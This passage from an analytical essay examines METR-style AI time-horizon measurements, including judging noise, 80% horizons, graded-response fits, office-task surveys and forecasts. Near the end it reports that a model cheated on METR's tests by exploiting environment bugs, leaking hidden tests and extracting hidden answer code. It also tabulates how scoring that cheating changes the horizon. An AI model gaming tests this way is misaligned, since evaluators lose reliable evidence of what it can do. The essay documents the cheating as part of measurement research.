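This is METR's formula with $b/s$ in place of $\beta$. The 50% point is the break-even time. The slope is the return to human effort divided by the judging noise. It does not depend on the AI's quality, so a better AI moves the curve to the right without changing its shape.

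The assumption about judging errors is common and underlies the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise choices into scores by treating the log-odds of preferring one item to another as the difference between their scores. Mazeika and colleagues used this model to rank AI systems on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, counting a judgment of no preference as half a vote for each side. The derivation adds only the assumption that the human's score rises with the logarithm of time.

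A study with one human version of each task can't measure this slope. The GDPval comparisons by Patwardhan and colleagues, for example, give only one point on each task's curve. Plotting all the win rates against the recorded times would produce a curve across tasks, but its slope could be very different. Suppose an AI's break-even time is always half the time the professional spent, or 4 hours on an 8-hour task and 20 hours on a 40-hour task. With the policy report's $b$ of 7.2 and a noise scale of 5, the AI would win 27% of the comparisons at every length. The curve across tasks would be flat and never reach 50%, even though the AI has a break-even time on every task.

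### Why an 80% point need not measure reliability

METR refers to the success rate behind a horizon as a level of reliability, so it is natural to read an 80% horizon as the length of work that the system does fairly reliably. On the single-task curve, this reading can be completely wrong. Setting the probability to 80% and solving for $t$ gives

$$t_{80} = h \cdot 4^{-s/b}$$

The AI's policy report has a break-even time of 8 hours. If the noise scale is 5, the AI wins 80% of the time against reports that took people about 3.1 hours. If the scale is 10, the time at which it wins 80% falls to about 1.2 hours, even though the AI's report is the same, because the evaluators are less consistent.

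| Human gain per doubling of time | Noise scale | Slope | AI wins 80% against | AI wins 50% against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 | 1.44 | 3.1 hours | 8 hours |
| 5 points | 10 | 0.72 | 1.2 hours | 8 hours |
| 10 points | 10 | 1.44 | 3.1 hours | 8 hours |
| 2.5 points | 5 | 0.72 | 1.2 hours | 8 hours |

We can estimate only the ratio $b/s$ from comparisons, so a shallow slope could mean that evaluators are inconsistent or that human work improves slowly. Averaging the impressions of four independent evaluators would halve the random noise. If $s$ starts at 10, this would move the 80% point from 1.2 hours to about 3.1 hours and leave the 50% point unchanged.

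Researchers could estimate the slope without an AI by having evaluators compare people's 8-hour reports with their 4-hour reports. The derivation predicts that evaluators will prefer the 8-hour report 73% of the time with a noise scale of 5, and 62% with a scale of 10. A noticeably shallower slope in the comparisons with an AI would suggest that something else is varying, such as the quality of the AI's reports.

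Reliability normally refers to how much the AI's work varies from one attempt to the next, but this variation may have little effect on the result. Suppose the standard deviation is 9 points for judging errors, 10 for differences between writers, and 5 for differences between the AI's attempts. If all three follow bell curves, the 80% point is 1.5 hours. Making the AI perfectly consistent would raise it only to 1.7 hours. A client who wants to know how often the AI will produce a bad report should have it write the report many times and look at the worst ones.

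METR's 80% horizons don't measure reliability alone either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as GPT-5's results showed. If METR's repeated runs on each task were independent and the fitted curves gave the right probability for every task, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. An 80% success rate at a given task length therefore comes largely from a mix of tasks the system nearly always passes and tasks it nearly always fails, so rerunning the system on the same task will often give the same result.

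Researchers disagree about how much these differences between tasks lower the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the difficulty of each task separately. Moss's model gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% chance of success on a 21-minute task of typical difficulty for its length. But if the task is picked at random from those of equal length, the chance is 80% only for tasks that take people about 0.8 minutes, because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate. METR's published 80% horizon was about 15 minutes.

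A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar analysis had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in METR's estimated human times as differences in difficulty. Moss's analysis implies that METR's 80% horizons are too long and the other implies that they are too short, so an 80% horizon deserves much less confidence than a 50% one.

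The formula also links the two horizons, because it has only two fitted numbers for each AI system. In its March 2026 note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve too shallow, which raised the estimated success rate on long tasks.

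The same note tested a version in which every AI system has the same slope. This version predicted results on unseen tasks better than any alternative, which suggests that the separately fitted slopes contain a lot of noise. With a shared slope, every system's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon adds no information about which system is more reliable.

### How far the horizon moves with the target

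For a fit across tasks, write the log-odds of success as $A - \beta \ln t$, where $A$ is the intercept. The horizon is where the log-odds are zero, so $\ln h = A/\beta$. If a stricter quality target lowers the log-odds by $d$ on every task, the new horizon is

$$h' = h\, e^{-d/\beta}$$

The change in the logarithm of the horizon equals the change in the log-odds divided by the slope. A slightly stricter target therefore moves the horizon, the point where the curve crosses 50%, only a little when the curve is steep but a lot when it is shallow.

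If an AI system has a 16-hour horizon, a target that halves its odds of success lowers its success rate on 16-hour tasks from 50% to 33%. The table shows the new horizon for several slopes, and the effect of an improvement that raises success on those tasks from 50% to 60%.

| Slope | Horizon if the odds of success halve | Horizon if 50% success becomes 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 9.9 hours | 21 hours |
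| 0.86 | 7.1 hours | 26 hours |
| 0.4 | 2.8 hours | 44 hours |
| 0.2 | 30 minutes | 122 hours |

With a slope of 0.2, a panel of evaluators that passes 50% of an AI system's work on 16-hour tasks would report a horizon of two working days, while a panel that passes 33% would report half an hour for the same system.

The last column shows why shallow slopes can also make progress look dramatic. Mertens and colleagues point out that if an almost flat curve moved up very slightly, the doubling time would be extremely short, even though the AI could do hardly any more of the work. They prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates at a given task length. This is sensible for any open-ended work with a shallow slope, because it avoids dividing by a small and uncertain slope.

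These calculations keep the human times fixed, although people usually take longer to meet a stricter target. Mertens and colleagues had experienced workers rate AI answers from 1 to 9, and fitted separate curves for minimally sufficient work (7 or more), work at least as good as an average worker's (8 or more) and superior work (9). All three curves use the same human times, so a superior answer that would take a person two days could be plotted as an afternoon's work.

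Updating the human completion times can cancel the effect of a stricter target. Suppose an AI has a break-even time of 8 hours on every task in a set of reports, people gain 5 points with each doubling of time, and the noise scale is 5. At a target of 75, the AI passes half of the tasks that take people 8 hours. When the target rises to 80, it passes 27% of those tasks, and the fitted horizon falls to 4 hours if nobody updates the times. But people need 8 hours to reach 80 on the tasks where they needed 4 hours to reach 75, so updating the times returns the horizon to 8 hours.

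The algebra is the same for any change in the target. Raising the target by $\delta$ points lowers the log-odds by $\delta/s$. Dividing this by the slope, $b/s$, gives $\delta/b$, and people's times grow by exactly the factor $e^{\delta/b}$. In this special case, the curve across tasks also has the same slope as the curve for a single task.

Real sets of tasks are unlikely to be this simple, because the AI's break-even time might be longer on tasks that take people longer. If it grows with the square root of human time, a target that doubles everyone's time halves the horizon even after the correction, and cuts it by three quarters without it. Correcting the times still removes an avoidable error, but someone has to find out how long people take at each level of quality.

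### Fitting several levels of quality at once

Researchers can grade the work and fit all the grades together instead of choosing one target. Psychologists have had a method for this since 1969, when *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores* (Samejima, 1969) introduced what is now called the graded response model. Samejima's reason for using graded scores applies equally well to long AI tasks. Questions that require deep thought take a long time, so an exam can include only a few. With so few questions, marking each answer right or wrong yields very little information about the person, and giving credit for partial progress yields more.

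In the logistic version of the model, the probability that a person with ability $\theta$ gets at least grade $k$ on a question is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sigma\big(\lambda(\theta - c_k)\big)$$

Each grade has its own threshold, $c_k$, and higher grades have higher thresholds. The number $\lambda$, called the discrimination, sets how sharply the question separates strong people from weak ones, and is the same for every grade. The chance of getting exactly grade $k$ is the difference between two neighbouring curves:

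$$P(X = k) = P(X \ge k) - P(X \ge k+1)$$

Samejima tried the approach on 883 junior high school students from the suburbs of Tokyo. In one puzzle, they had to work out which digits the letters in some sums stood for. Of the students, 202 solved it, 187 found the first two letters but got no further, and 494 did not get that far. Marking the puzzle only as right or wrong would put the last two groups together.

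To apply the model to time horizons, researchers can give all grades one slope and each grade its own horizon, $h_k$:

$$P(X \ge k) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h_k - \ln t)\big)$$

With only two grades, pass and fail, this model becomes METR's formula. The shared slope keeps the curves for different grades from crossing. Curves fitted separately can have different slopes, in which case they must cross somewhere, and beyond that point they would absurdly predict that more of the AI's work is excellent than is usable.

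In an invented example, an AI system does a set of tasks that take professionals 8 hours. Evaluators consider 70% of its work usable, 45% at least as good as the professional's and 20% better. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.86. The next table shows the results first with the same human time for every grade, then with the time people would need to reach each grade. The second calculation assumes that the ratios between these times are the same on every task.

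| Grade | AI success rate | Horizon with 8 hours for every grade | Human time for the grade | Horizon with that human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable | 70% | 21 hours | 4 hours | 11 hours |
| At least as good | 45% | 6.3 hours | 8 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Better | 20% | 1.6 hours | 16 hours | 3.2 hours |

The longest horizon is 13 times the shortest when all grades share one human time, but only a little over three times the shortest when each grade has its own. Much of the apparent gap between producing usable and excellent work arose because the single time was too long for usable work and too short for excellent work.

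The shared slope is an assumption about the work. Samejima justified it for questions that need the same kind of thinking throughout. Her model fitted the letter puzzle fairly well but fitted another puzzle of the same type badly, perhaps because solving it took several kinds of reasoning. Reports may have this problem too. An analyst might make a report usable by collecting the right figures, but need judgment to make it excellent. An AI system could collect figures well on tasks of any length but show steadily worse judgment as tasks grow longer. Researchers should therefore check whether separate slopes fit noticeably better before imposing a single one.

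The graded response model can also describe evaluators. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) replaces the student's ability with the underlying quality of a piece of work. It treats each wording of an AI grader's instructions as an exam question with its own thresholds and discrimination. If a typing error in the instructions makes the grader stricter, the thresholds move. The same approach could distinguish strict human evaluators from inconsistent ones, as long as several evaluators grade the same reports.

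### Whether an hour means the same thing on every task

Grades and thresholds alone don't give a result in hours. Samejima noted that the unit of ability is arbitrary. A test can rank three people, but it can't show whether the gap between the first and second is larger than the gap between the second and third. She suggested that relating ability to an important external variable might solve or at least reduce the problem.

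Time horizons express an AI system's capability in terms of human completion time. Nguyen and Fithian call the general method capability anchoring and divide it into three steps. Researchers first estimate how difficult each task is for AI systems and how capable each system is. They then estimate how difficulty depends on human completion time. Finally, they find the completion time at which a task's expected difficulty gives a particular system a 50% chance of success.

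In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they list five sets of questions that decide whether the resulting number means what people think it means:

1. Are the tasks representative of the real work that people care about?
2. Can one number for each task's difficulty and one for each system's capability describe the results well?
3. Does human time have an objective meaning, is that meaning the same on every task, and do researchers measure it well?
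4. Does human time predict how difficult a task is for AI systems?
5. Is the relationship between human time and difficulty the same for short and long tasks?

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the first three questions have satisfactory answers and test the last two. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts difficulty well overall, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises with time. An AI system can therefore cross that range quickly, just as a small improvement moves the horizon a long way on a shallow curve.

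Allowing for the flat stretch improved predictions for tasks left out of the fit on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures, although many of the differences for individual AI systems were too small to be certain. The estimates changed most for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. They see no reason to expect a straight line beyond the longest current tasks, which take about 30 hours. Difficulty could level off again or start rising faster.

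They also plotted the systems' estimated capabilities without converting them into human time. After they adjusted the scale, the estimates followed METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's figures may therefore be a good measure of relative capability even where the conversion into hours is wrong. That would make them more useful for comparing AI systems than for predicting when AI will be able to do a month of work.

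Open-ended work causes trouble with the third item on the list. Human completion times are noisy even for software tasks. About 29% of METR's tasks have no valid human time and rely on an expert's estimate. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four.

To judge the effect on horizons, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to times without noise. This correction reduced the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain and that the right reduction for the most capable models could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

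Most of METR's software times are meant to measure how long a skilled person takes to pass the test, and more human attempts would bring the average closer to that. For reports and designs, even accurately recorded times can measure different things. Three tasks could each have a recorded time of 8 hours because one person needed that long to meet a client's standard, another got bored and stopped, and a third had a deadline.

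The tests that Nguyen and Fithian propose might detect the effects of such a mixture without showing that the mixture caused them. If the different kinds of time occur at random, human time will predict difficulty poorly, just as it would if different tasks were hard for AI systems than for people. If most of the long tasks are freelance projects and most of the short ones are timed software problems, the relationship between human time and difficulty could bend where one kind gives way to the other. Readers might then mistake a change in how researchers recorded the hours for a change in what is difficult for AI systems.

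If a difference in standards multiplies every human time by the same factor, the slope and the trend don't change. Doubling all the times just doubles all the horizons. But the factor depends on how quickly people's work improves, which varies from task to task. The same rise in the target could double the human time for a report and multiply it by 16 for a design. If both tasks used to take 8 hours, they would move to 16 and 128 hours on the horizontal axis.

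## What logistic fits to open-ended work have found

Mertens and colleagues ran the largest test of METR's curve outside software by having workers rate AI answers to ordinary office tasks. They took the tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 of 18,786 tasks on which a text-only AI system might save a worker at least 10% of the time, and GPT-5 to turn these into scenarios of about 150 words that contain all the information needed for an answer.

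The July 2026 version of the study covers 12,078 scenarios for 6,648 tasks, and 41 AI models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The researchers recruited people online who had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each person read five models' answers to a scenario, without being told that AI had written them, and rated how a manager would judge each one. After discarding about a third of the data for reasons such as failed attention checks, the researchers had more than 60,000 ratings.

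In one scenario, a restaurant's payment system has failed and somebody has to write out three bills for a table of five, which would take a person an estimated 5 minutes. Two of the bills should have split a \$6 plate of calamari, but one model put the full price on both, so it charged the first guests \$63.08 instead of \$59.84. In another scenario, a training specialist has to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, which would take an estimated week. The bills have an endpoint because their totals are either right or wrong, but somebody could keep improving the leadership programme for months.

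Raters estimated how long each of these tasks would take a person, usually after reading the AI's answers, and nobody did the tasks by hand. Mertens and colleagues do not give the wording of the question put to raters or mention that it set a quality level. A rater might have pictured the leadership programme as a two-page outline, which could easily take a day, or as a finished plan with a budget for every site, which could easily take a month.

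### One set of answers, three horizons

The table shows the fitted curves for sufficient work (rated at least 7 out of 9), average work (at least 8) and superior work (9). In each formula, $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of human time, so the slope is how much the log-odds of success fall when human time increases tenfold.

| Quality target | Log-odds of success | 5-minute task | 8-hour task | 40-hour task | 50% horizon |
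|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | $1.02 - 0.27x$ | 70% | 57% | 53% | 100 hours |
| Average worker | $0.57 - 0.26x$ | 60% | 47% | 42% | 2.6 hours |
| Superior | $-0.52 - 0.21x$ | 34% | 25% | 23% | 0.2 seconds |

The success rates and horizons in the table come from the rounded coefficients. For sufficient work, the log-odds reach zero when $x$ is 1.02/0.27, or about 3.8, and $10^{3.8}$ minutes is roughly 100 hours. Mertens and colleagues don't name the unit of time, but only minutes fit their other results. For the median task, which takes 2.75 hours (165 minutes), the three formulas give success rates of 60%, 50% and 27%, which match the averages in the data. If the time were in hours, the first formula would give 71% instead of 60%.

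The 0.2-second horizon has no practical meaning. It is far shorter than any task in the survey and arises only because fewer than half the answers were superior at every task length. The 100-hour horizon is also weakly supported. In the first version of the study, published in March 2026 with 17,205 ratings, 90% of the ratings were for tasks of 30 hours or less.

Raising the target from sufficient to average work lowers the success rate on an 8-hour task by about 10 percentage points, but it shortens the horizon by a factor of nearly 40. Giving each target its own human time would not narrow this gap much. If average work took people twice as long, its horizon would rise from 2.6 to 5.2 hours, still about a twentieth of the horizon for sufficient work.

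Whether the study agrees with METR's can depend on which rating counts as success. In the March version, the best models from the second quarter of 2024 had a horizon of about three hours for sufficient work and nine minutes for average work. METR had found horizons of 8 to 15 minutes for models from that period. AI systems therefore seemed far better at office work than at software if sufficient work counted as success, but about equally good if the work had to be average.

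Small changes in the survey also change the estimated horizon substantially. Raters saw the models' answers in a fixed order before 4 February 2026 and in a random order from then on. For sufficient work, the ratings from before the change give a horizon of 30 hours, and those from after it give 165 hours. But the two fits predict almost the same success rate at the median task length (59% and 61%).

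### Why the horizon grows so much faster than the success rate

To measure progress, Mertens and colleagues fitted the leading models' results with a term for release date:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \delta R - \beta \log_{10} t$$

Here $R$ is the model's release date in years, $\delta$ is the yearly gain in the log-odds of success, and $\beta$ is the slope. Each year therefore raises the logarithm of the 50% horizon by $\delta/\beta$, and the horizon doubles every

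$$\frac{\beta \log_{10} 2}{\delta}\ \text{years}$$

For sufficient work, $\beta$ is 0.308 and $\delta$ is 0.411, so the horizon doubles every 2.7 months and grows about 22-fold in a year. Over the same year, the success rate on a task that the models initially passed half the time rises to 60%.

The doubling time is even shorter for better work, at 2.4 months for average quality and 1.6 months for superior quality. Between models released before 2025 and those released later, the log-odds of success rose by roughly 0.4 at all three quality targets, and slightly more at the highest. The curve for superior work is shallower, so a similar rise moves its 50% point further along the time axis. The shorter doubling time therefore doesn't mean that AI systems are improving much faster at excellent work.

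Failure rates show the opposite pattern, because models fail more often at a stricter target. On the pooled curves, the failure rate for an 8-hour task is 43% for sufficient work and 75% for superior work. If the log-odds of success rise by 0.41 a year at both targets, halving the failure rate takes about two and a half years for sufficient work and nearly four for superior work, because the superior-work rate has to fall by 37 points rather than 21.

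The two versions of the study support the researchers' preference for success rates over doubling times. With the additional ratings, the estimated doubling time for sufficient work fell from 3.8 months to 2.7, but the yearly gain in success rates hardly changed. It was 8 to 11 percentage points in March, and the July fit gives 10 percentage points for a task that starts at 50%.

The formula assumes that the slope stays the same as models improve. The data support this for newer models, which did better by about the same amount on tasks of every length. But larger models have a steeper curve than smaller ones. In the July fits, they were 10 points ahead on 5-minute tasks but only about 6 points ahead on 40-hour tasks.

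If the trend continued, success rates for sufficient work would reach 80–95% on most of these tasks by 2029. Reaching the same rates for superior work would take several years longer. The researchers regard this as an upper bound because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power as quickly as they have.

### Why the curve is so shallow

On these office tasks, making a task ten times as long lowers a 60% success rate to 53%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's software data, they got a slope of 1.08, which would lower the same 60% rate to 34%.

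The difference may be larger than these two slopes suggest. The slope of 0.86 used in earlier examples for a single AI system is about 2 on this scale, where one unit is a tenfold increase in human time. The slope of 1.08 is probably lower because it combines systems of very different ability. If a weak system fails most tasks longer than a minute and a strong one fails most tasks longer than an hour, each can have a steep curve while the average of the two curves declines gradually.

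The same kind of averaging doesn't seem to have flattened the office curve, even though the 41 models range from Llama 2 to GPT-5. The researchers found that the curves for individual models were not systematically steeper, and adjusting for differences between models left the slope almost unchanged. Adjusting for occupation reduced it to 0.17. They also checked whether METR's slope was steep only because some of its tasks take a few seconds. Without the shortest tasks, the slope fell only from 1.08 to 0.99.

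If raters misjudge how long tasks take, some short tasks end up among the long ones and vice versa, which flattens the curve. Mertens and colleagues simulated this effect by starting with a slope of 1.08 and adding random errors to the durations in their data. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the median error was a factor of 5.5, an error they consider implausibly large.

This test probably overstates how large the errors would have to be, because the simulation adds errors to durations that already contain the raters' mistakes. To reduce the slope to a quarter of its true value, errors must account for about three quarters of the variance in the logarithms of the reported durations. In the March data, the middle 80% of durations ran from 25 minutes to 30 hours. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, a median error of a factor of about 2.6 would be enough.

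That error is not much larger than that of METR's experts, whose estimates are off by a median factor of about 2 if 80% of them fall within a factor of four. People guessing from a 150-word scenario could well do worse, especially if they have different standards in mind. But errors this large would also mean that most of the tasks actually take between about 50 minutes and 7 hours. Such a narrow range is hard to believe, because the survey includes both restaurant bills and the design of a nine-month leadership programme. The slope was almost the same whether raters gave their estimates before or after they saw the AI's answers.

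Rating mistakes would also flatten the curve. Near a success rate of 50%, raters who gave the wrong verdict a quarter of the time would halve the slope. Duration errors with a median factor of 2.2 would halve it again, so the two together would reduce a slope of 1.08 to 0.27. One person rated all five answers to each scenario, so the survey can't be used to estimate how often a second rater would have disagreed.

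The researchers capped every AI answer at 700 words to limit how much raters had to read, so a week-long task required about as much writing from the AI as a half-hour task. Raters may have judged the leadership programme as a good short outline, even though they had estimated a week for the whole design. If so, the AI's task hardly grew as the human time increased, and there is little reason to expect its success rate to fall.

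The limit could also have had the opposite effect, if raters marked down short answers to large tasks. Without a version of the survey that allows longer answers, nobody can tell which effect was stronger. But the limit did remove much of what makes long projects difficult, such as keeping a 50-page report consistent. The scenarios also leave out work that requires opening files, using software or talking to people over several days. Week-long tasks usually involve more of this work than ten-minute tasks, so excluding it probably made the long tasks easier for AI systems relative to the short ones.

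**The structure of the work.** Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task may matter more than the inclusion of very short ones. In their model, a task that takes a person time $t$ contains a number of critical steps,

$$N = N_0\, t^{\gamma}$$

and the AI succeeds if it completes all of them before making a fatal mistake. The number of steps it can manage varies from attempt to attempt, and $\sigma$ measures how much it varies on a logarithmic scale. This gives a logistic curve with slope $\gamma/\sigma$.

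If $\gamma$ is 1, a task that is ten times as long has ten times as many critical steps. If $\gamma$ is 0.25, it has only 1.8 times as many, and the slope is a quarter as steep. A low $\gamma$ makes sense for some office work. One wrong line can make a program fail, but a manager may accept a training plan with one weak paragraph. A longer plan has more paragraphs but not necessarily many more ways to fail completely.

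The results for different occupations don't fit this explanation very well. In the March version, the slope was steepest for personal care and service, at 0.93, and only 0.25 for computer and mathematical occupations. If the subject of the work determined the slope, computing tasks should have produced results more like METR's. But many of the survey's computing tasks don't involve writing programs. In one, a network administrator plans a training session on new security software. The form of the work and how people judge it may therefore matter more than the field.

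These explanations could all be partly right, and the survey can't separate them. The most useful experiment would be to time how long professionals take to reach a stated quality on a set of long tasks, and have AI systems submit complete work on the same tasks. If the curve were still shallow, the structure of the work would become a much better explanation.

### Horizons from real conversations

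*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) estimated horizons from a million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and a million exchanges through its API, which lets other companies' software use its Claude models. All were from one week in November 2025. Claude read the anonymised transcripts and estimated how long each task would have taken a person without AI and whether it had succeeded.

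Anthropic presents the resulting graph of success against human time as a complement to METR's measurements. According to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), a set of notes on Anthropic's report, success falls to 50% on tasks that take humans about 3.5 hours for the API and about 19 hours for Claude.ai. The notes list METR's horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as about 2 hours.

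The gap between the two services probably reflects how people use them more than Claude's ability. On Claude.ai, users can correct mistakes, add missing information and ask for another draft. Appel and colleagues estimate that people and Claude spend an average of 15 minutes together on tasks that would take a person 3.1 hours alone. Each API record contains only one request and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. Claude rated 67% of the Claude.ai conversations as successful, compared with 49% of the API exchanges. The 19-hour horizon therefore measures what people accomplish with Claude's help, unlike METR's horizon, which is for an AI system working alone.

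Users also choose which tasks to give Claude. Someone who expects it to fail at a week-long analysis may never request one, or may ask for one small part at a time. The long tasks in the data would then be those users thought Claude might complete, so the success rate would fall more slowly with human completion time than it would on randomly chosen tasks.

The graph is also limited because Anthropic (2026) measured time and success at the level of O*NET tasks, so each point combines many requests of the same type. The most common type, "modifying software to correct errors", includes both fixing a typo and repairing a large program. The fit therefore compares kinds of work and can't show whether Claude fails more often on longer requests of the same kind.

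Attributing differences in success to human time alone could be misleading when the requests involve different kinds of work. Software development requests had an average human time of 3.3 hours and a success rate of 61%, while requests for help with everyday life averaged 1.8 hours and 78%. If human time alone explained the difference, the slope would be about 3 on the scale used for the office tasks, far steeper than METR's. But debugging a program is harder for Claude than planning a birthday party, even when both would take a person the same time.

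It also matters that Claude supplied both numbers. If it counts a conversation as a success because its own answer looks complete, it may miss errors that the user found later. With a curve as shallow as the one for office tasks, lenient judging that made a true success rate of 50% look like 55% would multiply the horizon by more than five.

Appel and colleagues checked Claude's judgments against a researcher's on a small set of conversations that users had shared as feedback. Earlier work had also found that Claude's time estimates correlate with actual times for software tasks. Appel and colleagues claim only that their measures point in the right direction, and they warn against treating them as exact. The measures are accurate enough to support their finding that success falls as human time rises, but not to distinguish a 10-hour horizon from a 30-hour one.

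Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise with the same framework for a week in February 2026. Comparing horizons from successive reports would be difficult even if Claude's judgments were perfect, because people give harder work to better models. The success rate could therefore stay the same or fall as models improve.

### Where human time fails to predict success

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, Kwa and Cheng applied METR's method to other sets of tasks. According to METR's summary, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter. A system with a two-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on those visual tasks.

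AI systems' poor vision explains much of that gap. A person can easily see and click a button, while an AI system may misread the screen and fail at the first step. Human completion time is a poor predictor of how hard a task is for an AI system when the task depends on something people find effortless. Design work could have a similar problem, since a person notices at a glance that two parts of a layout overlap, but an AI system might miss it.

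Mertens and colleagues note that this follow-up does not report the shape of the logistic curve for each set of tasks. So it can't show whether the shallow slope they found is specific to their survey or common outside software.

A more surprising failure comes from SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test based on paid freelance software jobs. OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, although higher-paying jobs might be expected to take longer and be harder for an AI system. METR's note says its author still doesn't know why.

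Price may be a poor substitute for hours. A client might pay a lot for a quick repair because the fault is costing them money, or very little for a long job that many freelancers want. Recording the hours would show whether this explains the flat relationship between price and success. If the relationship were also flat for hours, that would be evidence that human time can fail to predict success even for software, so the missing endpoint could not be the only reason for the shallow curve in the office survey.

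When the slope is close to zero, the horizon becomes meaningless. In the March version of the office survey, about three quarters of the 22 occupational groups had slopes statistically indistinguishable from zero. Legal work had a success rate of 47% and a slope of 0.04, which gives a 50% horizon of about six seconds if its typical task takes two and a half hours. Food preparation and serving had a success rate of 66% and a slope of 0.01, which gives a horizon many times longer than the age of the universe.

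## Whether the missing endpoint undermines forecasts from task horizons

Nobody would base a forecast on a horizon longer than the age of the universe. But people do extrapolate METR's software horizons to a month of work, and some treat the resulting date as the time when AI systems will be able to do month-long projects in general. A sceptic could object as follows:

1. Forecasting automation from time horizons requires each task to have a duration of its own, whoever does the task and whoever judges it.
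2. Open-ended work has no such durations.
3. Open-ended work is a large part of what AI systems would have to do to automate the economy broadly.
4. A one-month horizon on software is therefore little evidence about month-long reports, designs or studies.

Two critics of METR make arguments similar to parts of this one. Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, argues that METR's benchmark "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. He describes it as a set of "contrived software engineering tasks whose 'lengths' are spuriously determined". He thinks automatic scoring is one of the things that make the tasks unrealistic, and that METR should have presented performance on its messier tasks as the main result. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

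Most of his criticism, though, is about the people METR timed. METR had only about three successful attempts per task and recruited participants mainly through its employees' professional networks. It also paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work unless they expected to win the bonus for being fastest.

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis writes that "tasks don't have a freestanding duration to discover". A task that takes one group of people two hours could take another group one hour or four. This applies equally to tasks with an endpoint and open-ended ones, so Lewis's point undermines the contrast the sceptic relies on.

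### Software durations depend on choices too

Evidence from repairs to METR's own software supports Lewis's argument. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers at these repairs. The simplest one, writing comments in ten files, took a maintainer about 5 minutes and a contractor 93. Three AI models never fully completed it in about 30 attempts.

The maintainers' and contractors' times are both real, but the contractors' times are more useful for predicting what AI systems can do. On these repairs, the models did about as well as the contractors' times would suggest and worse than the maintainers' times would. The sample is small, but it shows that researchers don't have to find a task's true duration. They can choose whose time to record, check that it predicts AI success, and keep to that choice.

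Using different people's times for different tasks can distort the trend. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, includes estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours learning the code. Kwa and colleagues had contractors try six of the problems. On the four estimated to take under 15 minutes, the contractors averaged 33 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes that METR had assigned to such problems. On the two estimated to take one to four hours, they averaged 132 minutes, close to the assigned 120.

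The estimates therefore make weaker models look worse, because those models can mostly do only short tasks. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew about sixfold on METR's tasks but more than sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified. The two sets contain different tasks, so the estimates may not explain the whole difference.

Automatic tests require judgment too. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

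| How METR treats the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. At one doubling every seven months, going from 11.3 hours to 270 would take more than two and a half years, yet the model behaved the same way in all three cases. METR instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems.

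The sceptic's first premise, that tasks must have durations of their own, is too strict. Software tasks don't have them either, which weakens software horizons without making open-ended ones any sounder, but human time still predicts difficulty for AI fairly well on METR's tasks. Forecasters need only a rule for assigning times that stays the same from short tasks to long ones and from one year to the next.

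METR's rule for software is mostly to time skilled contractors who pass the test and to count cheating as failure. A rule for reports also needs a quality target, and the same change in that target can lengthen some tasks far more than others. This makes a consistent rule harder to write for open-ended work, but the four definitions of success and duration show that it is possible. The second premise is better stated as a claim about the available data, which mix times from people with different standards and reasons for stopping.

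### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

Large errors in the horizons need not change a forecast much if they are off by the same factor at every task length. Kwa and colleagues use o1 as an example. Going from its horizon of 39 minutes to a month of work (167 hours) takes about eight doublings, which is 4.8 years at 218 days each. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the forecast would slip by one doubling, or 0.6 years. If instead the doubling time were twice as long, the forecast would slip by 4.8 years.

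More generally, if every horizon is too long by a factor of $k$ and the doubling time is $T$, correcting the error delays the forecast by

$$T \log_2 k$$

If METR had timed people who were 5 to 18 times as fast at every task length, its forecast date for month-long tasks would be 1.4 to 2.5 years later.

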